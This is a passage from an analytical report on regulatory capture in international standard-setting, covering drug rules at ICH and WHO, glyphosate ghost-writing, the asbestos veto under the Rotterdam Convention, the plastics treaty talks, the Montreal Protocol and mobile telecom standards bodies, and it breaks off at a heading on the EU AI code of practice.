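The case of the engineered mice is fairly strong on the four tests for capture. Companies had access that others lacked, the rule changed in their favor, and they controlled the evidence that kept the change in place. It is harder to prove that they caused the original decision, because European regulators also wanted to drop the mouse test. Harm is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

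Berman's main complaint about ICH is that its standards are too high. Regulators apply rules written for new patented drugs to generics (copies of drugs already on sale), and experts agree that this is scientifically unnecessary. The cost falls on generic makers, who were not represented when the patent-holding companies helped write the rules. The mostly non-commercial developers of drugs for neglected tropical diseases face the same requirements, which Berman links to a fall in such research. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* makes a similar criticism of ICH's rules on running trials, which regulators and industry agreed on without enough advice from academic experts on trial methods. Monitoring can add 30% to 40% or more to a trial's cost.

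These complaints are compatible with Abraham and Reed's. Large drug companies gain from cheaper tests on their own products and can also gain from fixed costs that smaller rivals struggle to pay, much as Stigler expected. But a burden on outsiders may be accidental. Berman says the effect on neglected diseases was perhaps unintentional, in which case it was a failure of representation, not capture.

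ICH has since admitted more of the missing parties. The generic makers' association joined the Management Committee in June 2018, along with regulators from China, Singapore and South Korea, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018). Nigeria and South Africa became full members at a meeting in November 2025. RQA reports that ICH also adopted a guideline there on pharmacoepidemiology, the study of drugs' effects in large populations. Specialists in that field had earlier complained, in print or in interviews with Wiktorowicz and colleagues, that ICH shut them out when it wrote its rules on monitoring drugs after approval. Those rules let companies design and run much of the monitoring.

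Recent technical assessments are more favourable. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* credits a 2023 ICH guideline with substantially reducing separate national requirements for studying how gene therapies spread through the body, but finds that older ICH rules do not fully suit living cells. The reduction is evidence that joint drafting can remove duplicate work, but not that the resulting safety standard is right.

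### Patents and painkillers

Drug companies have also shaped international rules without a seat on the body that wrote them. The best-known case is TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Susan Sell traced its origins in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003). In 1986 the heads of Pfizer and IBM helped form a committee of twelve large American companies. The committee persuaded business federations in Europe and Japan to back a common position, and in 1988 the three groups published a detailed proposal that government negotiators drew on. The final agreement required members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines, which many developing countries had not protected. An adviser to the committee told Sell that it got 95% of what it wanted.

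*The Business Of Treaties* (Durkee, 2019) argues that companies acting in this way do more than lobby governments at home and have become international actors in their own right. The companies behind TRIPS still needed a powerful government. The United States had its own reasons to want the agreement, could threaten trade sanctions, and could offer poorer countries better access to its markets. The companies mainly contributed a worked-out text and a coalition behind it. Whether the public aim suffered is disputed, because patents raise the price of existing medicines but also help pay for new ones. In 2001 trade ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, which suggests that many of them thought the public aim had suffered.

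The WHO opioid case is less certain. In May 2019, two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, published a report alleging that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had influenced two WHO documents on pain treatment (from 2011 and 2012) through experts and organisations it funded. The report objected to the documents' reassuring claims about dependence and their advice that strong opioids had no maximum dose. WHO withdrew both documents that year. It cited new scientific evidence and said the withdrawal would also address concerns about the experts' conflicts of interest.

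Palliative care specialists protested that the report was inaccurate and that patients in poor countries often cannot get morphine at all. The withdrawal does not show that Purdue changed the text, since an expert who takes a company's money might have held the same view without it. But doubts about its authors' independence made the advice hard for WHO to defend, which also harmed patients who needed pain relief.

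### WHO's middle course

By then WHO had adopted new rules on outside organisations after years of argument about corporate influence. The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), known as FENSA, is less strict than the tobacco treaty, which excludes the industry, but stricter than ICH, where companies and regulators draft rules together. It bans engagement with the tobacco and arms industries. Other companies may meet WHO, answer questions and supply evidence, but may not formulate advice or take part in decisions. WHO also refuses staff on loan from companies and does not accept company money for work on norms and standards.

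Before engaging with an organisation, WHO must investigate it and then assess the risks of the particular proposal. It may go ahead only if the benefits to public health outweigh the remaining risks and the expense. A public register describes the organisations and their dealings with WHO. The framework also allows WHO to treat a charity as a company if companies control or strongly influence it. UN accreditation makes fewer distinctions between organisations. Durkee (2017), in *Industry lobbying and interest blind access norms at international organizations*, counted 462 organisations in the UN's civil society database that listed themselves under business and industry, including the World Coal Association.

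FENSA governs WHO's relations with institutions, so it might have helped WHO spot an organisation that depended on a drug maker's money. But individual experts are covered by separate rules on declaring interests, so FENSA alone would not have prevented the alleged influence over the opioid guidance.

In a report to its Executive Board, WHO (2019) said that the permissible outside contribution to its standards had been "hard to define", because it needs outsiders' data but must avoid their undue influence. It also described the cost of its checks as an unresolved problem. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes*, which examined consultations on alcohol policy, found the checks inadequate.

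Critics disagree about whether better checks would be enough. Baby Milk Action's *Evaluation of WHO’s Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA)* (2019) objects to the framework itself, mainly because it lets business associations gain official relations with WHO. Associations with this status can attend meetings of WHO's governing bodies and ask to speak, but cannot vote. WHO's evaluation that year could not answer the objection because it was limited to how well staff had carried out the framework. Rodwin's *WHO’s Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) criticises WHO's draft advice to governments on nutrition for letting them weigh benefits against risks without a separate check for conflicts of interest. Rodwin links the problem to WHO's search for money after members cut their contributions.

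WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has defended a more open approach. "FENSA is not a fence," he told the Executive Board, citing work with Google on an app that encourages exercise, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO aims to broaden dialogue with civil society*. Unlike a technology company, which has little to lose from advice to walk more, a drinks company could lose sales from advice to drink less. FENSA calls only for "particular caution" with businesses whose products harm health.

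NCD Alliance's *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (January 2026) welcomed progress in carrying out FENSA but warned of a growing number of proposals involving companies while WHO is short of money. The alliance, which campaigns on chronic diseases, wants WHO to extend the tobacco ban to fossil fuel companies and the makers of alcohol, unhealthy food and drink, and breast-milk substitutes, but it did not ask for a ban on drug makers.

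## Chemical companies, contested evidence and the consensus rule

Makers of pesticides and industrial chemicals seldom draft international rules alongside regulators, as drug companies do at ICH, but they can influence the outcome in two other ways. They can control the evidence on whether a chemical is harmful, and the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how extensive this control can be. Where a treaty requires consensus, they can also block a decision with the help of only a few friendly governments. The best-known example is chrysotile asbestos.

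### The split over glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies disagreed.

Regulators make the manufacturer test a pesticide and pay for the tests, so nearly all the animal evidence comes from companies. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) found only one published study of whether glyphosate on its own causes cancer in rats. IARC and the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, therefore both relied mainly on industry studies. IARC used six, which it knew only from summaries that regulators had published. EFSA read the original reports and accepted five more studies that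 IARC had not considered.

Tarazona and colleagues, who worked on the EU assessment, think this extra evidence may explain much of the disagreement. The two sides also judged the human evidence differently. Some studies that compared people with and without non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, found a link with glyphosate, but studies that followed people over time did not confirm it. IARC called this evidence limited, while most of the EU's experts called it very limited.

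Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely…*, put more weight on the statistics. Researchers can test whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, or compare one dosed group with the undosed animals. Suppose four groups of 50 mice receive evenly rising doses, starting from zero, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 of them develop a tumour. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance, but would produce a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom groups about 6% of the time, which is above it. Under the EPA's own guidelines, a significant result on either test is enough to rule out chance. Chartres and colleagues found that the EPA and EFSA had nevertheless dismissed positive trends partly because the paired comparisons were not significant,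 which makes it easier to miss a real carcinogen.

Regulators are sometimes stricter than IARC. Among 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed, Tarazona and colleagues found that the EU's classification was stricter for 14 and less strict for 11. IARC also relied largely on the industry's own studies when it found what it considered sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, so the companies' control of testing did not hide every unfavourable result.

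Chemical companies may have affected which results regulators saw. Regulators give little weight to studies that do not follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for running and recording tests, and academic studies often do not. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* reports that regulators relied mostly on industry tests for genetic damage, only about 1% of which were positive. A harmless chemical would produce a low figure, but a company designing the tests would also want one. Regulators could reduce the doubt by charging the manufacturer a fee and choosing the laboratory themselves.

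### A review with hidden authors

Companies can also influence how other scientists summarise the evidence. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. A Monsanto employee had hoped it would become "'the' reference" on the subject, according to an article in Undark (2025), and it became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate.

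In 2017 a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin lymphoma made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee proposed to save money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

The journal did not act until Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes asked it to retract the review in July 2025. The notice appeared online that November, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), though Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) dates the formal retraction to 5 December. The editor, Martin van den Berg, gave several reasons:

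- Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review without credit as authors.
- Its conclusions on cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed.
- Monsanto may have paid the authors without the review disclosing it.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replies that the review thanked Monsanto's scientists in its acknowledgements. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of ghost-writing. In July 2026, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, called for the journal to reverse its decision, arguing that nobody had shown a scientific weakness that justified the retraction. Van den Berg has refused. Thanking people for "scientific support" does not tell readers that those people wrote the text, and leaving out relevant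 studies is a scientific weakness in a review.

Another publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating two later papers that support glyphosate's safety (Retraction Watch, *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026). Kaurov thinks these papers matter more to regulators than the 2000 review did. Their authors stand by them. One paper openly named a Monsanto employee as a co-author and came with raw data from the industry's animal studies, which outsiders could check.

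### What the ghost-writing says about the hazard

The emails are strong evidence that Monsanto hid its part in the review, but weak evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer, because the retraction did not change the underlying studies of animals and people. EFSA had read the original reports, so its conclusion did not depend on the review. The EPA says its next assessment will not rely on the review either, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported that the EPA expected to finish that assessment in early 2027.

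The scientific dispute continues. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released three draft reviews of existing studies on glyphosate. According to a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the reviews found strong evidence of cancer in animals and an association with blood and lymph cancers in people, though the human studies were not fully consistent. The blogger Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the reviews contain no new data and that existing data show little sign of a link. The institute belongs to the health department led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of glyphosate, so pressure on the science no longer comes only from the manufacturer.

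The EPA's answer now matters more to Bayer. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

On the four tests, Monsanto had access to evidence that others lacked, and regulators reached the conclusion it wanted. But regulators might have reached the same conclusion without the ghost-written review, and whether the public was harmed depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer, which is unsettled.

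### Chrysotile and the power to block

The consensus rule has been the main obstacle to international regulation of chrysotile, or white asbestos. WHO recognises chrysotile as a carcinogen, but builders in many developing countries still use it in pipes and roofing.

The Rotterdam Convention, a UN treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, lists substances that can still be traded but that exporters may ship only if the importing country's government has agreed to receive them. The expert Chemical Review Committee recommends chemicals for the list, and the conference of the parties decides by consensus whether to add them. Before the 2006 conference, the committee found that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria for listing. Governments have blocked its listing at all ten regular conferences from 2006 to 2025.

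Insurance Journal (2011) named that year's objectors. The lists for 2017 and 2023 come from two opponents of asbestos, the union federation IndustriALL (*Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed*) and Kazan-Allen (*UN Convention Defiled*).

| Conference | Governments reported to have objected |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
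| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

In 2025 some of the main producing countries again refused to accept the listing of chrysotile. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) called it the longest-running of all the committee's proposed listings. The same conference listed two pesticides but could not agree on chrysotile or seven other recommended chemicals or formulations, including mercury and the weedkiller paraquat. The parties meet next in 2027.

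Under the consensus rule, a single government can block a proposal. If a treaty has 160 members and each independently has just a 1% chance of objecting, the proposal has about a 20% chance of passing (0.99 to the power of 160). If a three-quarters vote were enough and every member voted, it would take 41 governments to block the proposal. An industry that faces a consensus rule can therefore concentrate on the few countries where it matters most to the economy.

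It is harder to say whether the asbestos industry caused these vetoes. The Canadian member of parliament Pat Martin said that Canada had pressed its customers, including India and Vietnam, to oppose listing in 2008, according to Medindia's *Carcinogenic White Asbestos Not Added to Toxic Export List*. The British workplace safety magazine Hazards reports that the International Trade Union Confederation blames the International Chrysotile Association, which the confederation calls an industry front. But a government can oppose listing to protect mines, jobs and exports without being lobbied. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its mines had stopped producing, which suggests that trade had mattered more to it than doubts about the science. Such a veto can defeat the treaty's aim as thoroughly as capture would, even if no company influenced the text.

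In 2017 some governments proposed allowing listing by a 75% vote when consensus failed, which would have brought the treaty into line with two related conventions on hazardous waste and persistent pollutants. Governments that opposed listing asbestos blocked the proposal. Another attempt at reform failed in 2023. A serious argument for the consensus rule is that the treaty needs exporting countries to police their own companies, and a country that has lost a vote may do so half-heartedly or leave the treaty. That argument is weaker here than in most treaties, because listing only obliges exporters to respect the importing country's decision.

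### Counting lobbyists at the plastics talks

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly launched negotiations on a treaty to end plastic pollution. The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a campaign group, has counted the fossil fuel and chemical company lobbyists at several sessions. It found 196 in Ottawa in April 2024 and 221 in Busan later that year, according to the Mail & Guardian. It found 234 in Geneva in August 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *INC-5.2*. The Geneva lobbyists outnumbered the combined delegations of the EU and its 27 member states. The Indian Panorama's *Plastics Treaty* reported that at least 19 of them sat in national delegations.

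CIEL counts the people on the UN's provisional list of participants who have disclosed a tie to one of these industries. The count probably misses some lobbyists, because they can register through a think tank or not mention the tie. The list also shows who registered, which may differ from who attended. A headcount measures access rather than influence. The 19 in national delegations may matter more than the other 215 together, because they could influence their governments' positions from inside.

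The Geneva session ended without a treaty. About 100 countries want one that addresses the growth in plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production. The oil producers have their own reasons to protect the industry, much like the exporters of asbestos.

In 2026 the committee's chair, Julio Cordano, held informal meetings with the heads of delegations. Some observers who want a strong treaty complained that they were shut out of these closed meetings, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*. Cordano then wrote a paper of options for negotiators, described in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. One option would exclude the production of new plastic from the treaty. A campaigner at the Environmental Investigation Agency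 said the paper "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano defended the paper as a way to reach a treaty everybody can accept.

The industry has not got everything it wants, because the paper also includes an option to phase out plastic products that contain chemicals of concern. Delegates planned to discuss the paper in December, before formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano said in October that a deal was possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

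### The UN's new panel on chemicals

In June 2025 governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution to assess the evidence for all such negotiations. It had 127 members by the end of January 2026. The founding meeting sent a draft conflict-of-interest policy to the panel's first full session, held in Geneva in February, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). The session dealt almost entirely with rules of procedure and left many of them unresolved, as the campaign network IPEN complained in *Science-Policy Panel Talks Close, with Little Talk of Science or Policy* (2026).

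The conflict-of-interest policy of the UN's climate science panel covers any current interest, financial or otherwise, that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Experts declare their interests on a form, and a committee decides difficult cases. The policy distinguishes interests from opinions, so publicly calling for a ban does not by itself give a scientist a conflict. Under a rule like this, a manufacturer's toxicologist would have a conflict when assessing the manufacturer's own chemical, but a consultant whose contract ended last year might not. The rule covers only the people who write the assessment, so if most of the studies they review come from manufacturers, even an independent panel depends on the industry's evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI may face the same problem.

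### Why industry experts helped to save the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the main counterexample to the view that industry experts weaken international rules. Governments adopted it in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They have since phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls.

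The parties get technical advice from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which has worked under terms of reference since 1989, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Its committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration, include company engineers and consultants. One co-chair, Helen Tope, has declared that her consultancy advises industry as well as governments.

The arrangement worked for CFCs partly because the largest producers could also make the substitutes. A phase-out would end their CFC sales but create a market in which they had an advantage over smaller rivals. Companies that used CFCs, such as electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with them, had no particular loyalty to them and wanted a working substitute before the supply ran out. If a CFC producer said that no substitute was ready, a competitor with one to sell had an incentive to contradict it.

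Governments had also set the phase-out dates themselves. Once a company knew what year it would lose CFCs, it gained little by stalling, and it could learn what others had found by sending an engineer to the committee. As the atmospheric science grew more alarming, governments brought the dates forward. The protocol lets them do this by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, so a few producing countries could not hold out indefinitely, although a few have done so over asbestos.

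Governments also asked the panel narrow questions about whether a given use had a workable alternative, how much the alternative would cost and how soon it would be available. They did not ask how much damage to the ozone layer was acceptable, and the panel's terms of reference keep it from recommending policy. An engineer could give a biased answer about refrigerators, but other engineers could test the claim in a laboratory.

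### The exception for methyl bromide

These conditions applied much less to methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Its producers had less to gain from the alternatives, and American growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors. Whether an alternative worked depended on the crop, the soil and the local pests, so a committee could not settle the question with one test. Experts with ties to the methyl bromide industry disagreed with other experts about which alternatives were feasible.

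Developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, apart from exempted uses such as quarantine treatment. The wording of one exemption helped growers keep the gas longer. For CFCs, a country could get an exemption only for an *essential use*, one necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, such as asthma inhalers. The methyl bromide exemption was for a *critical use*, which required a country to show that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that no technically and economically feasible alternative was available. Growers could therefore base a claim on their own costs, and they held most of the information about those costs.

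The United States sought large exemptions and in 2005 received one for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. This was at most weak capture, although the growers and producers had access to the experts, the rule took their losses into account, and the exemptions delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. The U.S. government wanted to protect its farmers anyway, and the permitted amounts shrank over the following decade because each exemption was temporary and the parties had to approve any renewal.

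In 2012 the parties adopted new guidelines on disclosure and conflicts of interest for the panel. In their decision, they stressed the need to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The guidelines do not bar people with industry ties. One expert on alternatives to methyl bromide has declared past work with companies that used it. Experts also learn through such work whether the alternatives are effective in a field.

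## Telecom standards and the power of those who contribute most

On the Montreal Protocol's panel, engineers from rival companies could check one another's claims, but governments had already decided what to phase out and when. In mobile telecoms, companies write most of the rules. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a consortium founded in 1998, produces the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G networks. It had more than 850 members by 2024, according to *6G* (2024), and companies join through one of seven standards organisations in Asia, Europe and the United States. A phone works on a network only if both follow the same specification, so these documents affect almost everyone who owns a phone.

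### How companies write a mobile specification

*Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes 3GPP's work as "contribution-driven", meaning that progress depends on what members submit. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, explains the main steps:

1. At least four members back a proposal for a new feature, called a work item.
2. Company delegates submit written contributions, and a working group discusses them and revises the draft.
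3. When the draft is about 80% complete, a more senior group approves it. After that, members can alter it only through a formal change request.
4. The seven standards organisations turn the finished specification into standards of their own.

Members submitted more than 100,000 contributions in 2021, according to IPWatchdog (2021). That is about 400 per working day, more than a company with two or three engineers can read, let alone answer.

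Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), each group must seek consensus, and the chair can call a vote if that fails. Votes are rare, but the voting rules affect the bargaining beforehand. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, so in a ballot of 100 votes, 30 against defeat it. A corporate group that has joined through enough subsidiaries can cast 16 of those 30. The chair also words the question and, when there are two options, decides which one members vote on first.

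A member that misses three face-to-face meetings in a row loses its vote. If it cannot send a delegate, it may ask other members to present its views, or ask the chair to introduce its documents, though the chair can refuse. These rules apply to every member, but a company with a large standards department can follow them much more easily.

### How resources become influence

According to Leiponen's counts, 3GPP members began 363 work items in 2000. More than 300 companies belonged to the consortium, but only 58 joined the coalitions that proposed these items.

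| Company | Times in a work-item coalition, 2000 | Chair and vice-chair posts, August 2000 | Change requests submitted alone, 2001–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 39 | 4 | 364 |
| Motorola | 34 | 5 | 169 |
| Siemens | 32 | 2 | Over 100 |
| Nokia | 30 | 8 | 244 |
| Vodafone | 16 | 3 | Over 100 |

Such concentration can be harmless. Many of the other members probably joined to learn about upcoming standards, and a change request may just correct a mistake.

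Large companies also prepare their proposals outside 3GPP. In 2002 Motorola belonged to 35 industry bodies in wireless telecoms, including 3GPP, and taking part in just one could cost millions of dollars a year. In the smaller groups, companies can agree on a draft and recruit supporters before the rest of 3GPP sees it. Anyone who objects later has to persuade the others to reopen a nearly finished text.

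Leiponen tested whether this helps by comparing 122 members, controlling for size, patents, type of business and private alliances. Each additional industry body a company belonged to was associated with about 25% more chair and vice-chair posts. Companies with more memberships also had a larger share of their change requests approved. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points per membership, but this is the effect on an underlying tendency to succeed, which can fall below zero in the model, so the effect on actual approval rates is smaller.

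This comparison covers a single period, so it cannot rule out that companies with good engineers both join more groups and win more arguments. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, addressed this by tracking companies over time and using two events that changed their connections: a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. Taking part in consortia led companies to contribute more to new specifications, and the connections they made there helped them get change requests approved.

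The later study is good evidence that connections cause influence, but neither study measured whether the specifications became worse for the public. A company that discusses a proposal widely may also improve it. However, a 1990 study of standards committees by Weiss and Sirbu, which Leiponen cites, found that a proposal was more likely to succeed if its backers were large and submitted many contributions, while technical superiority made no significant difference.

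### Commercial interests and delay

Companies that want different things can also delay each other. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but people from the private sector made up about half of participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. Some of them brought commercial disputes with them, as when Microsoft and AOL submitted competing proposals for instant messaging.

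In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a technology, and the proposals improve while the members argue, so some delay is worthwhile. The delay becomes excessive when the winner gains a private advantage, such as royalties or a head start, and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. The losers then hold out in the hope that their own technology will win in a later round.

The data cover 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 (Simcoe 2010, an earlier version of the article). Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of commercial addresses on each working group's mailing list, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercially important technologies may also be more complicated, so a simple comparison could mislead. To estimate how much delay had other causes, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes after the same review but not as standards, which companies have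 little reason to fight over.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to agree on a standard. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months, while the average standard took 774 days. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

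Late standards harm the public, although in Simcoe's model a committee that holds out longer may also end up with better technology. The study shows harm from commercial conflict, but it does not show that any company turned a standard to its own advantage.

### Patents filed just before meetings

The most valuable thing a company can gain from a mobile specification is often an *essential patent*, which every product following the specification has to use. Owners usually promise to license such patents on fair and reasonable terms, but they can still earn a great deal. Kang (2014), in *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, reports that in 2013 Microsoft agreed to pay Nokia €1.65 billion for a ten-year patent licence. By 2021 companies had declared more than 72,000 groups of related patents essential to at least one standard, five times as many as ten years earlier.

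A patent can become essential to a standard because it covers the best solution to a problem, or merely because its owner persuaded a committee to adopt wording that matches its claims. Kang recounts one way to get such patents, as described by the former head of a large company's research laboratory. The company sent staff to a standards meeting, and afterwards they sat in a hotel room, combined ideas other participants had mentioned, and immediately prepared patent applications.

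In *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2013) examined whether companies timed patent filings around the first 77 meetings on two mobile standards, W-CDMA for 3G and LTE for 4G, held over more than 12 years. They traced over 14,000 patents from all 939 participants and from people who did not attend. The rate at which companies filed patents they later claimed were essential was much higher during or just before meetings than at other times. The patents filed around meetings also had considerably lower technical merit. The practice was most common among companies that had led the previous generation of mobile technology and those active at several stages of production.

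The timing has an innocent explanation. 3GPP publishes its members' contributions, and an inventor who makes an idea public before applying for a patent can lose the right to one. A careful company would therefore file just before a meeting even if its idea were excellent. This does not explain the patents' lower merit, but researchers usually measure merit by counting how often later patents cite a patent, which is only a rough guide to its value.

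The published version of *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) warns that these patents may raise prices, keep out competitors and make the standard needlessly complicated. The study did not measure the effect on prices, but it comes closer than Leiponen's or Simcoe's to showing both influence and harm, because a patent that adds little to a standard still costs every other manufacturer money.

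### What rivalry can and cannot prevent

If a phone maker owes a patent owner a royalty of $1 on each phone, the owner gains what the maker loses, so each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. The network operators that buy equipment also want low prices, and in Leiponen's comparison they held significantly more chair and vice-chair posts than other companies. These opposing interests on prices and patents can offset each other, making it hard for any single company to capture the specification.

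Suppose a privacy safeguard would add $1 to the cost of every phone. All the makers would save money by leaving it out, and none would gain much by arguing for it. Their engineers could agree quickly and sincerely that the safeguard was impractical, and the minutes would show only consensus. An industry can capture a rule this way even while its members compete fiercely on everything else. Someone from outside the industry would have to attend the meetings, understand the drafts and make the case for the safeguard.

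Rivalry between companies can also fail to keep patent royalties down. If every maker owes the same royalty, they can all pass the cost on to customers. Companies with many patents can license them to each other, while newcomers have to pay in full or stay out of the market. Leiponen cites research on GSM, the main second-generation standard, which found that Motorola and its partners, including Nokia and Ericsson, largely kept Japanese equipment makers out of Europe in the early 1990s.

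### Chinese proposals at the ITU

Companies that sell surveillance equipment benefit from rules that allow more surveillance. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* adds that the proposals covered video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019).

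The Chinese companies had more room to influence standards at the ITU because European and North American companies take part heavily in 3GPP and the IETF. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* notes that developing countries are also more likely to adopt ITU standards as policy. CFR's *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) says the companies hoped to open up new markets there.

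The companies used a right that every company member of the ITU has. The leaked documents show what they asked for, but not that the final standards changed in their favor or that anyone's privacy suffered. More contributions from Western companies might not have helped, since a European maker of the same cameras would also prefer few limits on their use.

Governments reacted more strongly when Huawei and its Chinese partners asked the ITU in 2019 to work on New IP, a replacement for the internet's basic protocols. Several Western governments feared that it would give states more control over what people do online, and the IETF saw no need for it. The proposal stalled. China's government supported it, and China Telecom is state-owned, so the aim in these cases, as with state tobacco companies, may have been the government's as much as the companies'.

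### Votes weighted by turnover at ETSI

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of the seven organisations behind 3GPP, gives large companies a formal advantage. Companies join ETSI directly, and in weighted votes those with higher turnover get more votes. The European Commission complained in its February 2022 standardisation strategy that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing all interested parties.

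The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) responded by reserving three decisions to the national standards bodies when the Commission has asked for a standard:

- whether to accept or refuse the request
- whether to accept new work items needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard.

The rule has applied since 9 July 2023, and the Commission may send requests only to organisations that comply with it. According to the regulation's preamble, national bodies are best placed to ensure that standards reflect the EU's interests and values, as well as the public interest. The preamble gives no example of a standard that companies had distorted, so the change was a precaution against a conflict of interest.

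It also reduced the influence of other countries. Agence Europe (2022) reported that standards bodies from outside the EU can no longer hinder work the Commission has requested. At CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes, only members from the European Economic Area now make the three decisions, according to CEN-CENELEC (2023).

Control over requests and work items lets national bodies keep a company from setting the agenda at the start. But the regulation does not change who drafts the standards, and Leiponen's results suggest that companies gain much of their influence during drafting. National bodies can also appoint company employees as experts, as they do for the European AI standards, and a multinational can seek seats on the national committees of several countries. The three restrictions do not apply when ETSI writes a standard that the Commission has not requested.

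## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU had 13 independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whereas company engineers draft most mobile telecom standards. Companies, campaigners and academics could comment. In April 2025, two campaign groups accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the code. The experts finished it that July. They had published three drafts, so outsiders can test the accusation by comparing those drafts with the final text.

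### How the experts drafted the code

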